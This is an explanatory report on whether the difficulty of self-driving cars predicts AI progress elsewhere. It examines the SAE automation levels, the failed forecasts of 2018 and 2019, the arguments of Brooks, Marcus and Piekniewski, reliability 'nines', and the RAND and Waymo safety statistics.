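# Does the difficulty of self-driving predict AI progress in other fields?

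## Driving automation, and three ways it could predict progress elsewhere

A self-driving car is a road vehicle whose software does some or all of the driving. Engineers have built experimental ones since the 1980s, and from the 2010s they relied increasingly on deep learning, which also underlies today's chatbots, image generators and code-writing programs. People outside the car industry watch self-driving partly because of this shared technology and partly because driving looks like a fair test of AI. Most adults learn to drive in a few months without special talent, so a machine that cannot drive seems unlikely to manage anything harder. When driverless cars missed the dates that companies had announced, some commentators, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks in *AGI Has Been Delayed*, took the delay as evidence about AI in general. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has no agreed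 definition, but it usually means a system that can do nearly all the intellectual work a person can.

### The levels of driving automation

Regulators and companies use a scale from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). SAE, an association of engineers in the vehicle and aerospace industries, defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). It splits driving into steering, controlling speed, and watching the road and reacting to what appears there. It also includes a fallback, which is bringing the car to a safe stop when a part fails or the car reaches conditions it cannot handle. The level depends on which of these jobs the system takes over from the human, and on whether the system works only within limits, such as certain roads, speeds or weather. SAE calls those limits the operational design domain.

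At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed at the same time, while a human watches the road throughout and steps in when needed. The supervision is necessary because, according to SAE, there are events a Level 2 system cannot recognise or respond to. The best-known example is Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which changes lanes and makes turns but still requires a driver to monitor the road, as Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*. Tesla added "Supervised" to the name after California regulators accused the company of misleading customers. It has since dropped the name "Full Self-Driving" in Europe, after Germany called it misleading, according to Lambert (2026) in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*. Level 2 is commonly called driver assistance, although SAE uses that term for Level 1, where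 the system either steers or controls speed but not both.

At Level 3, the system does all the driving, but a human must stay ready to take over on request. At Level 4, the system also provides its own fallback, so a passenger may sleep, but only inside the design domain. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, is the standard example of Level 4. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that it had opened in 14 cities by September 2026. In October, the company announced that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa could hail a ride (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*). Waymo's design domain has geographic limits. After an autumn expansion, the San Diego zone reaches north to La Jolla (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*), and the service does not operate beyond the edge of the zone.

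A Level 5 car would have no such boundary. SAE's definition requires it to drive on any road in its region of the world, in all conditions in which a typically skilled human could reasonably drive. It may stop and wait in white-out snow, floods or glare ice, as a sensible human would. Nobody has built one, but such a car could, for example, pick up a passenger at a hotel in Tampa and finish the trip at a farmhouse in Vermont, after dark in February, on roads that no company has prepared for it. "Driverless" covers both Levels 4 and 5, since at either level no human in the vehicle has to watch the road or take over. Private buyers can get neither. According to NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, every vehicle on sale in the country needs the driver's full attention at all times.

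SAE warns against reading its levels as a ranking of difficulty. Airport shuttles on fixed, fenced tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, but a Level 3 system that handles open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather has to be far more capable. So a forecaster learns little from hearing that a company "has reached Level 4" without also knowing where and in what weather its system can drive.

### The puzzle

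By late 2026 AI systems had proved famous theorems that mathematicians had left open for decades, and they wrote most of the code at the leading AI laboratories. Robotaxis had arrived too, "but only in some cities" (Domonoske and Schmitz, 2026), and no car could drive everywhere. AI was doing work that very few people can do before it had fully mastered a skill that ordinary teenagers learn. Someone who used driving in 2018 to predict progress across AI would have expected other fields to advance about as slowly, and would have been badly wrong. Yet people still make the argument. In July 2026 the computer scientist Yann LeCun (2026), formerly of Meta, cited the continuing absence of Level 5 cars in a post on X that called the G in AGI "nonsense". Either driving was never a good guide to progress in other fields, or it predicts something other than what people used it to predict.

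### Deep learning, corpora and nines

Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose result depends on many adjustable numbers, often billions. During training, a program feeds in an example, compares the network's output with the output the engineers want, and shifts each number slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this with one example after another, many millions of times. The network ends up with something that works like a rule for what a pedestrian looks like, although nobody wrote one, and it works best on situations that resemble the examples.

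A model learns from a large body of recorded examples, called a corpus. IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* quotes LeCun's estimate that a person would need half a million years to read a language model's corpus. No staff could annotate that much text by hand, so language models use self-supervised learning, in which the answers come from the data itself. The training program hides the next word of a sentence, the model guesses it, and the program checks the guess against the text. Each page provides several hundred of these exercises. Video from a car allows a similar exercise, with the next moment of the recording as the answer, but the recording shows only what one driver did and may contain nothing about an emergency that no camera has yet filmed.

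Each nine of reliability is a tenfold cut in the failure rate. A system that succeeds 99% of the time has two nines, and one that succeeds 99.9% of the time has three; a failure rate of *f* gives −log₁₀ *f* nines. The count needs a unit, such as per trip, per mile or per task. If a car fails on one trip in a hundred, someone who rides twice a day will have about seven bad trips a year. At four nines, the same rider would wait nearly fourteen years for one, on average, but a fleet that makes 100,000 trips a day would still have about ten bad trips daily. Each added nine also multiplies the testing needed by ten, so observing ten failures takes about 1,000 trips at two nines and 100,000 at four.

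### Three arguments from driving to everything else

People who reason from cars to the rest of AI tend to run several arguments together, and these can fail separately.

The lower-bound argument is that any general AI must be able to drive, so general AI cannot arrive before driverless cars do. *If AGI is imminent, why can't I hail a robotaxi?* (Bouchard, 2023) gives a probabilistic version. Driving seems to need far less reasoning than AGI would, so if AGI were going to arrive by 2030 or 2035, one would expect somebody to have achieved Level 5 early on, and by 2023 nobody had.

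An AI that masters tasks people find much harder than driving, but still cannot drive everywhere, would count against this argument, and by late 2026 such AI existed. A defender can reasonably reply that such an AI is not *general* until it drives, but this makes the argument true by definition, so it cannot be used to predict when AI will prove theorems or write software. To make such predictions, the argument must also assume that tasks are hard for machines in roughly the same order as they are for people.

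LeCun's version of the argument is about how efficiently machines learn, so robotaxis spreading to more cities would not refute it. *Yann LeCun Says LLMs Are 'Incredibly' Useful* (Gairola, 2026) reports his complaint that no car can teach itself to drive in 20 hours of practice, as a 17-year-old can. He is correct about the cars, but the comparison leaves out the experience the teenager had before those 20 hours. By LeCun's own estimate, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in, through the eyes, about as much data as the largest language models train on.

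The shared-method argument is that cars and chatbots both rely on deep learning, so a stall in driving signals a stall in the method. A column in Communications of the ACM, published shortly after California approved round-the-clock robotaxis across San Francisco, argued that safety in driverless cars still depended too much on the vagaries of data and too little on reasoning, and that this should remind readers of language models. If deep learning itself were the obstacle, it should slow every field that uses it. But another field has progressed rapidly with deep learning while cars have improved slowly, which suggests that something particular to cars is holding them back. The evidence is still consistent with a weaker claim, that cars and chatbots share a weakness that does much more harm on a road than in a draft email.

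The reliability argument predicts that other fields will also progress slowly from impressive demonstrations to dependable products. Its best-known advocate is Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead AI at Tesla. *Self-driving cars aren’t nearly a solved problem* quotes an interview in which he calls this progress "a march of nines" and describes each nine as taking a constant amount of work, so going from 99% to 99.9% takes about as much work as going from 90% to 99%. This is a practitioner's rule of thumb, not a law, but it explains why an impressive demonstration, which may need only the first nine, can be years away from a product.

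The reliability argument would be in doubt if, within a year or two of the first convincing demonstration, people began to leave AI unattended on work where mistakes are serious, and the mistakes stayed rare. Success where mistakes are minor, or where somebody checks the output before it matters, would not refute the argument, because such work doesn't require the later nines of reliability. Karpathy allows for this by exempting vibe coding, in which a person lets a model write software and barely reads the code.

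### Capability and deployment

Much of the disagreement over these arguments comes from confusing capability, what a system can do in a test, with deployment, what people let it do unattended. The SAE levels make the two easy to confuse because they describe the role the manufacturer designed for the human, not how well the software drives. By SAE's reasoning, a driver who stops watching the road is still the driver. According to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026), some owners use Tesla's software for 95% of their trips, but it is still a Level 2 system and the person at the wheel is responsible throughout.

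Those owners' trips show that the software can do a lot, but not that it could do the same trips with an empty driver's seat, because an alert human was there to catch the errors. *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Waymo calls the plan of evolving driver assistance into full self-driving a "false summit". Waymo is a rival with a strong reason to criticize Tesla's method, but a car that makes one serious mistake in a thousand trips really is useful to an attentive driver and dangerous without one.

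The replies to Bouchard show the same confusion from the other side. Bouchard had written that every driverless project still kept a human in the loop, either in the driver's seat or on call remotely. A commenter under *If AGI is imminent, why can't I hail a robotaxi?* answered that people in San Francisco, Phoenix, Beijing and several other Chinese cities could already hail one, that the remote staff resembled a roadside-assistance line, and that the barriers to wider rollout were "political and regulatory, not technological". Someone else pointed out that staff at Cruise, then Waymo's main American competitor, stepped in remotely every few miles. Both sides cited real facts, because a car can run with nobody inside it and still rely on remote staff. How often it needs their help is a better measure of its capability than whether anyone is in the driver's seat.

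The commenter was too quick to rule out technology, but right that a small service area can have other causes. Karpathy says there are few Waymo cars because they are not yet economical. SAE adds that a company may limit a design domain for revenue or risk-management reasons unrelated to what the software can handle. So a robotaxi zone might end where the car stops being safe, where a regulator has not yet given approval, or where rides would lose money, and these look the same from outside.

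The lower-bound and shared-method arguments are about capability, so a city that lacks robotaxis because of permits or prices is not evidence for either. The reliability argument is about how long people take to trust a machine to work unattended. Slow deployment is much more relevant to that argument, though a delay caused only by permits or prices would not support it either.

This report uses nine cases, some from driving and some from other fields, chosen because they differ in how serious a mistake is, who can check the work, how much recorded experience exists and how large a computer the job allows. Comparing them gives some chance of telling which of these factors slowed progress in driving automation.

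## The forecasts of 2018 and 2019 that took driving as a verdict on AI

By 2018 driving had become the public test of AI, largely because many companies had promised self-driving cars by a certain date. The promises below come from The Verge's *Self-driving cars are headed toward an AI roadblock* (2018); Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* (2018); a talk by Chris Urmson, who then led Google's self-driving project; and an article in The Ringer that Brooks quotes.

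| Who | Said in | What would happen | By |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, Tesla | 2015 | Teslas have "complete autonomy" | 2017 |
| Chris Urmson, Google | 2015 | His elder son needs no driving licence | late 2019 |
| Musk | 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | 2017 |
| Musk | 2017 | Owners can safely sleep in a moving Tesla | about 2019 |
| General Motors | by 2018 | It builds a car with no steering wheel | 2019 |
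| nuTonomy | by 2018 | Thousands of driverless taxis run in Singapore | 2019 |
| Ford | by 2018 | It has a fully autonomous car | 2021 |
| Musk | 2019 | A million Teslas drive so reliably that nobody needs to pay attention | 2020 |

None of these predictions came true on time. Urmson's promise was half a joke. In *How a driverless car sees the road*, he said a date was hard to give because the problem was so complicated. He then told the audience that his son was 11 and could get a licence in four and a half years, and that the team was "committed to making sure that doesn't happen". The Ringer was still mentioning his son four years later.

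From 2016, Tesla also let customers pay in advance for "full self-driving", which it would switch on later with a software update. In *AI winter* (2018), a blog update from October of that year, the AI researcher Filip Piekniewski noted that Tesla had just removed the option from its order page because it was "confusing". Musk had also promised a coast-to-coast drive without human help, first for 2017 and then for the summer of 2018, but in August 2018 he told investors that it was no longer a priority.

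Other features of driving made its progress easy to follow. Any adult can see that a car has run a red light, while few people can tell whether a program has played a good move at Go. Companies testing in California had to report their disengagements, the moments when the software handed back control or the safety driver took over, so outsiders could compare the figures year by year. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, federal investigators published how the software had classified her as the car approached.

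Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, said in 2018 that reaching 99.9999% safety by the early 2020s would require safety drivers' interventions to fall by more than 60% every year, and that he did not believe they were falling "anywhere near that fast". Popular Science suggested that the actual decline was about 20% in some years and in single digits in others. A tenfold cut takes two and a half years at 60% a year and about ten years at a steady 20%.

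There were good reasons to watch driving closely, but the forecasts of 2018 and 2019 depended on driving being typical of AI, and a field can be easy to watch without being typical.

### Piekniewski's AI winter

Piekniewski published his first post, *AI winter is well on its way*, on 28 May 2018, and it had nearly 250,000 views by October. An AI winter is a collapse in funding and interest after a period of high hopes. One followed a 1966 government report that found machine translation slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. Another began in the late 1980s.

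Piekniewski thought that the next AI winter was near and that self-driving showed this most clearly, because it required deep learning to work in the real world. He called self-driving "by far the biggest blow" to deep learning's reputation. Nvidia had promoted end-to-end driving, in which a single network turns camera images into steering commands, but according to the California reports its car could not go ten miles without a disengagement. Tesla's Autopilot could not yet stop at an intersection or recognise a traffic light.

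Piekniewski also argued that in deep learning generally, extra computing power helps little without far more data, and that in practice only simulated games could supply the data. AlexNet, the network that started the boom in image recognition in 2012, had about 60 million adjustable numbers. Later networks used up to a hundred times as much computing power, but he thought that most of the gains had come early on. The projects that used far more computing power, such as DeepMind's AlphaZero, played games, where a simulator can generate as many examples as the program needs.

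The first half of this conclusion has held up fairly well, but the second half was wrong, because written language was already available in enormous quantities. Brooks counts hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers in the models trained on it, which is thousands of times as many as AlexNet has. Piekniewski had asked whether a network a thousand times bigger than AlexNet would give qualitatively better results, and answered "Apparently not".

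He thought Nvidia had trouble because a camera image contains a huge amount of information while a steering command contains very little, so each example corrects the network only slightly, and it picks up accidental patterns. He came close to the remedy when he proposed training a system to predict everything it would perceive next, as well as the action. This is self-supervised learning, and language models apply the same idea to words.

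Piekniewski gave no date for the AI winter he predicted. He compared it to a stock market crash, almost certain to come but impossible to time. In a follow-up in June, he added that hype is a lagging indicator, so sold-out conferences and confident press releases were to be expected just before the collapse. He may have been right that hype lags, but this reasoning meant that good news could not count against his forecast for years.

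In the June post he did make some testable claims. He predicted that each death caused by a self-driving car would halve the number of venture capitalists likely to invest in AI. He called autonomous vehicles the "focal point" of AI investment and also the application least likely to work. He argued that Waymo's tests without safety drivers proved nothing, because they took place in a quiet part of Phoenix at no more than 25 miles per hour, with staff watching remotely. In the October update he predicted that Karpathy's "software 2.0", the idea that engineers would train programs instead of writing them, would fail like the expert systems of the 1980s.

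He was right about the carmakers' schedules for the next few years. He quoted a source at General Motors who told Reuters that "nothing is on schedule", and GM's subsidiary Cruise missed its planned 2019 launch. But the AI winter he forecast has not come, and trained programs have spread far beyond cars. Waymo's service, then limited to a quiet part of Phoenix, now operates in more than a dozen cities.

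The October update also shows how quickly a list of AI failures could go out of date, even then. Piekniewski noted that no AI had solved *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game that learning programs had long failed at, and on 1 November he added that OpenAI apparently had. Self-driving also relied on deep learning, but progress there took years rather than days.

Not everyone expected an AI winter. *AI Winter Sets In*, a newsletter item from the online teaching company DeepLearning.AI, conceded that the hype was excessive but noted that AI was earning significant revenue and that technical leaders knew deep learning's shortcomings. In *My thoughts on the film Autonomy* (2019), Urmson, who by then ran the self-driving company Aurora, similarly doubted that his industry could be in a hangover while it still attracted so much money. Neither argument would have persuaded Piekniewski, who expected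 money and enthusiasm to last until just before the end.

### Marcus's experiment

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University and a long-standing critic of deep learning, made a more careful argument in The Verge, based on the difference between interpolation and generalization. A network that has seen thousands of labelled pictures of ocelots can interpolate, deciding whether a new picture belongs with them. A person who had seen only housecats and jaguars could also generalize, working out that an ocelot is something in between. A network trained only on those two animals can't do this, and Marcus thought that deep learning was bad at generalization.

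If driving consists mostly of recognising familiar objects and following rules, deep learning should manage it. But if serious accidents mostly involve something new, collecting more miles will not help much. Marcus called driverless cars "a scientific experiment where we don't know the answer".

Asking people to behave more predictably around self-driving cars might well make robotaxis easier to launch, but the cars' success would then not show whether deep learning can cope with surprises. Andrew Ng, who sat on the board of the self-driving company Drive.ai, told The Verge that many companies' cars could probably handle a person on a pogo stick in a crosswalk, but that the government should also ask people to be "lawful and considerate". Brooks, in *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars*, refused to believe that Ng had said this. He replied that if changing everyone's behaviour were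 an option, we could do it today and prevent the 35,000 deaths a year on American roads without any self-driving cars.

Marcus cited chatbots as a precedent for failure. Companies had promised them in 2015, he said, but "they're not any good because it's not just a matter of collecting data". A good chatbot has to respond to what a person has just said, so replaying old conversations isn't enough. The Verge therefore asked whether self-driving cars would keep improving, as image search and voice recognition had, or get stuck like chatbots.

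Four and a half years later, ChatGPT was the best-known AI product in the world. Marcus was right that chatbots needed more than stored conversations, and he still regards language models as unreliable. But his comparison was wrong about which field would advance next. Chatbots, the supposedly hopeless case, advanced first, largely through the data collection he had thought insufficient.

### Does a shared method mean a shared stall?

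Piekniewski argued from a stall in cars to a stall in AI. Written out, the shared-method argument has four steps:

1. Driving software and most other modern AI rely on deep learning.
2. Progress in driving has stalled.
3. It has stalled because of a limit that deep learning will meet wherever people use it.
4. So progress in the rest of AI will stall too.

The conclusion follows only because of step 3. There was already reason to doubt that step in 2018, because image search and speech recognition used the same method as self-driving cars and were doing well.

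Neither man's evidence supported step 3 as it stands. The limit Piekniewski found was a shortage of data, and some fields have plenty. Marcus said that deep learning suffers "to the extent that surprising new things happen", which varies by task, as does the number of errors people can accept. According to MIT IDE's *Gary Marcus Probes AI's Limitations* (2017), he said at a seminar in late 2017 that 80% accuracy may be fine for advertising or recommendations but not for diagnosis or driving. In an interview for a Packt book, he suggested that big-data systems might reach 99.99% accuracy in Manhattan and still be much worse than human drivers.

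If we replace step 3 with what they did show, we get the narrower conclusion that AI progress will also be slow wherever examples are scarce, surprises are common and mistakes have serious consequences. Marcus later argued for a similar conclusion in *Face it, self-driving cars still haven’t earned their stripes*, a 2023 essay republished by Communications of the ACM. He predicted that unless researchers found new ways to handle unusual cases, the troubles of driverless cars would recur in automated doctors, automated psychiatrists, all-purpose assistants and home robots. This is a much better forecast than a general AI winter, and it is a form of the reliability argument.

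### Brooks's lower bound

Brooks needed no claim about deep learning. In May 2019 The Ringer reported that Urmson, who had once hoped for plentiful driverless cars by 2020, now expected them to spread over "the next 30 to 50 years". Brooks built his argument on that figure:

1. A general AI with human-level capabilities could drive a car at least as well as a person.
2. Cars that can drive themselves wherever a person could are 30 to 50 years away.
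3. So general AI is at least 30 to 50 years away.

Brooks added that driving is "a very low bound", so the real wait should be much longer. In a book by Martin Ford, 18 experts guessed when AGI would arrive, and their average was 2099. Brooks had said 2200, but he wished he had said 2300 and thought the others were on average wildly optimistic.

The argument is valid. Let T(x) be the date when a machine can first do x. If general AI means a single system with every human skill, it cannot exist before the last skill arrives, so

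T(general AI) ≥ max{T(driving), T(translation), T(proving theorems), …}.

If T(driving) is 2050, general AI comes in 2050 or later, because it arrives at the latest date on the list. But this sets no lower bound on the date of any other item. T(proving theorems) could be 2025 or 2200, and either would be consistent with Brooks's premises.

Several commenters thought Brooks was claiming more than he was. One wrote that cars would need something close to a complete AGI, and another agreed with what they took to be his view, that a lack of AGI was holding cars back. Brooks answered that he had claimed that AGI requires driving, not that driving requires AGI. The second claim would make driverless cars a sign that AGI had arrived, and he said he was not sure it was true even of Level 5. Others objected that cities could rebuild roads to suit the cars. He agreed that they probably would but called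 this irrelevant, because a car that needs special roads does not do what a human driver does.

A more serious problem is that Brooks's first premise doesn't clearly hold for AGI in the usual sense, which covers only intellectual work. It holds for an AI that can do everything a person can, but a system could do an accountant's whole job without being able to drive. The lower bound therefore gives no reassurance to anyone who worries about AI taking office jobs or speeding up AI research.

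Marcus reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Rethinking “driverless cars”*. He wrote that if true self-driving is this hard after more than $100 billion of investment, dreams of AGI arriving soon are probably "wildly unrealistic". His argument treats driving as a sample of how hard human abilities are to automate. It therefore doesn't require driving to be part of AGI, but unlike Brooks's argument, it depends on the assumption about the order of difficulty.

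### What Urmson meant by 30 to 50 years

One commenter on Brooks's post questioned the second premise, citing four interviews in which Urmson expected early deployments soon. In 2018 Urmson said that Aurora's partners would like to launch in 2020 or 2021, with tens of thousands of vehicles. In *How long will it take to phase in driverless cars* (2019), a Verge interview from the month before Brooks's post, he expected small-scale deployments within five years, followed by a phasing-in "over the next 30 to 50 years".

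Brooks told the commenter that he was "mining words to find a story that is not in them". He said Urmson clearly thought Level 5 was 30 to 50 years away, and that there would of course be smaller deployments in the meantime, in limited and usually closed areas where a confused car could simply stop. He rejected the idea of going from no cars without safety drivers to tens of thousands by 2021: "No. Not going to happen." The commenter replied that Level 4 taxis in selected areas would still be a huge milestone, since they would change the lives of residents.

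Brooks was right about 2021, and right that a robotaxi confined to a set area is not Level 5. The commenter was right about the next few years, because by the end of 2024 Waymo was carrying passengers without a driver in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. But neither of them settled whether Urmson had given a date for Level 5. Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?* reports that in June 2019 he told Slate that robot cars would appear in a handful of cities in five to ten years, and that it would take 30 to 50 years "until they're everywhere".

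That sounds like an estimate of how long it takes to replace a country's cars. Americans keep their cars for a long time (a commenter on Brooks's earlier post put the average age at 11.7 years), and it also takes time to build factories, get permits and set up service depots. A car able to drive anywhere might exist decades before such cars are in use everywhere. Brooks compared this figure with predictions of when the first AGI would appear. For a fair comparison, he needed either the date of the first Level 5 car or the date when AGI would be in use everywhere. The lower bound is still valid with the right date, but Urmson hadn't given one.

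### Brooks marks his own forecasts

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published dated predictions about cars, AI and space travel, and he has promised to grade them every year until 2050. Most take the form "no earlier than" a given year. Brooks (2026) concluded in the eighth review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, that they had held up pretty well, though he had been "a little too optimistic" overall. He also keeps a list of twenty predictions that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen had fallen due, and none had come true.

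The awkward entry is Brooks's forecast that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off before 2032. By January 2025 Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early by his own reckoning. He doesn't count the forecast as a miss. He has a category, "hemming and hawing", for things that look like what he said would take longer but turn out to have undisclosed humans in the loop. He also complains, after two dozen rides in 2025, that Waymo chooses where to pick him up and rarely drops him right at his house.

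Brooks's complaint about robotaxis' reliance on human help has substance. On 20 December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco, and Waymo's cars blocked intersections. Waymo said its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Brooks thinks the rate of human intervention will decide whether robotaxis make money, and so whether they spread.

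Brooks has since relaxed his standard, however. In the summer of 2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026), he decided to count services with remote operators when judging another of his forecasts, that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. He declared that forecast correct eighteen months early. He is very likely right, since Waymo would have to more than triple its 14 cities in little over a year. But if remote help is acceptable there, his forecast for 2032 looks wrong, unless his trouble with drop-off points is enough to make it correct.

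His record on AI matters more to the question of what driving can predict. In 2018 he expected that by 2020 the popular press would declare the era of deep learning over, and that a "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He counts large language models as that next big thing, and credits himself with predicting that somebody would already have published the key idea. The paper behind them, *Attention Is All You Need*, had come out in June 2017. He admits he had no idea that it would be language models. Yet in the same scorecard he describes them as the same sort of networks as before, with many more layers. The advance that arrived in 2023 was more deep learning, applied to text, and a forecaster who took the trouble with cars as a sign that deep learning was running out would have missed it.

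Brooks now says that self-driving has proved "much harder than every one believed", and he applies the lesson most directly to humanoid robots. He expects most of the early companies to close, as they did in self-driving, and the survivors to redefine the product as something more achievable while keeping the name. This claim is about machines that have to work among people, so it is much safer than a claim about all of AI.

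The scorecard also contains the best objection to Brooks's use of Urmson in 2019. Brooks writes that research ideas, hype, large-scale deployment and changes to the world's economy move at very different speeds, and that many people wrongly assume the speeds are the same. Urmson's estimate of 30 to 50 years was for deployment, but Brooks had used it to predict when something would be invented.

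## Waymo's mileage and the error rate that driving demands

In 2018, self-driving cars still had to improve a great deal to match human drivers, who very rarely kill anyone. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and in 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would take more than 8,000 years to cover 100 million.

### Ten nines

Alyssa Vance (2022), in *Humans are very reliable agents*, turned the death rate into an error rate. She assumed one death per 100 million miles and 100 decisions in every mile:

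10⁸ miles × 10² decisions per mile = 10¹⁰ decisions for each fatal error

One fatal error in 10 billion decisions is a reliability of 99.99999999%, or ten nines. (Her post prints one nine too many.) The best models in 2022 scored about 99.9% on MNIST, a standard test of reading handwritten digits. Redwood Research, an AI safety group that was studying worst-case failures, got a text generator to about 99.997%, but it still failed 300,000 times as often as Vance's driver. Like Karpathy, Vance thought that each extra nine typically takes the same amount of engineering effort. By that rule, the text generator was less than halfway to ten nines.

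She offered these figures as rough estimates, and the figure of 100 decisions a mile is a guess. At 1,000 decisions a mile, the driver's reliability would be eleven nines. Measuring reliability per mile avoids guessing the number of decisions, and one death per 100 million miles is eight nines.

One of the better objections, from commenters under her post, was that very few of a driver's decisions are matters of life and death, and that a second decision can usually correct a bad first one. If *e* is the chance of an error in one decision, and *k* is the chance that an error ends in a death, Vance's figure implies only that *e* × *k* = 10⁻¹⁰. A driver who makes an error once in 1,000 decisions, or once every ten miles, would match that figure if one error in ten million killed someone. Most of the ten nines would then come from recovery, as when the driver drifts, notices and steers back,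 or another driver brakes.

Engineers need a car that catches its own errors and does something harmless when it is unsure, as people do when they slow down for an object they can't identify. The neural network itself doesn't need ten nines. One commenter thought that a digit reader could gain several nines by answering "I don't know" to the most confusing 0.2% of images. But a car that is unsure usually stops, and stopping can be dangerous too.

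Other commenters pointed out that engineers design roads and vehicles around human mistakes. One said that test drivers steered more precisely with a joystick than with a steering wheel but crashed more, because it was too easy to make an extreme movement by accident. Some of the nines therefore come from a century of highway and vehicle design. Robots benefit from this work too, but less, because they make different mistakes. Lane markings and barriers help a drowsy human, but nobody designed them for a car that treats a closed ramp as open. Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis in June 2026 after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*).

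Another complaint was that the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or texting, so a sober and attentive driver is much safer than Vance's figure implies. Whether a robotaxi has to match the average driver or a good one depends on whom it replaces, and the standard should be higher if it replaces professional taxi drivers.

Given these objections, Vance's ten nines are a poor specification for any one part of the car. The objections don't change the death rate per mile, which the whole system still has to match.

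### Proving it by driving

It takes a very long time to show that a car has reached such a rate. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, worked out how long. Suppose a fleet kills someone with probability *F* in each mile. Its chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *F*)ⁿ. If that chance is only 5%, then a fleet that does drive *n* miles without a death gives us 95% confidence that its true rate is no higher than *F*:

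(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3 / F

The last step works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − *F*) is almost exactly −*F* when *F* is tiny. For 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, *F* is 0.0000000109, and 3/*F* is 275 million miles.

This is the easiest test, because it assumes a perfect record. A single death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also considered fleets that do have failures, and measured them against three human rates:

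| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is no worse than people, after a perfect record | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own failure rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| It is 20% better than people | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

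The bottom row also assumes that the company wants an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Meanwhile, the human death rate would be changing. It fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't prove their cars are safe by test driving them before they sell them.

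The need for evidence about deaths slowed self-driving, and this had little to do with how capable the software was. A company can run a chess program against itself a million times overnight, but it can only collect evidence about deaths by putting cars on roads, and it shouldn't remove the human driver until it already has good reason to think the cars are safe.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion of the RAND calculation, a researcher objected that Kalra and Paddock treat a car's mileage as the only thing known about it. He wrote that nobody would build a car without abundant precautions, so the useful question is how much the driving adds to the confidence that developers already had. He conceded that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that the answer depends heavily on that earlier confidence. Simulation is one way to build that confidence. Waymo reconstructed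 fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver.

A bigger fleet also lets Waymo gather evidence of its safety faster. When Waymo was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week, the engineer Philip Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that it would need perhaps 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than an average American driver. NetChoice, a technology lobby group, says Waymo now gives more than 500,000 rides a week, which would cut Koopman's estimate to about two years.

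### Waymo's 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver: 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and nearly 9 million in Atlanta. Waymo (2026) had earlier reported a pace of more than 4 million miles a week, so the total must have passed Kalra and Paddock's 275 million within days.

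But the 275 million figure assumes a fleet with no deaths, and people have died in crashes that involved Waymos. In January 2025 a speeding Tesla hit a group of stopped cars in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo. Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks such incidents, calls this the first fatal crash to involve a truly driverless car. That September, in Tempe, Arizona, a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian, and another vehicle then struck the rider and fled, according to Boing Boing (2025). In August 2026 a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

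None of these deaths looks like the Waymo's fault, but the human figure counts every death, whoever caused it, so a fair comparison has to include them. If the deaths in San Francisco and Tempe were the only ones by June 2026, Waymo's rate was 0.74 deaths per 100 million miles, somewhat better than the human rate of 1.09. But with only two deaths, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 2.7, so Waymo could be ten times safer than people or more than twice as dangerous.

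The comparison is also crude. When two cars collide, the national death rate is based on the miles driven by both, while Waymo's is based only on the miles driven by its own car, which makes Waymo look worse. The national figures also include freeways, country roads and motorcycles. Waymo agrees that it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone.

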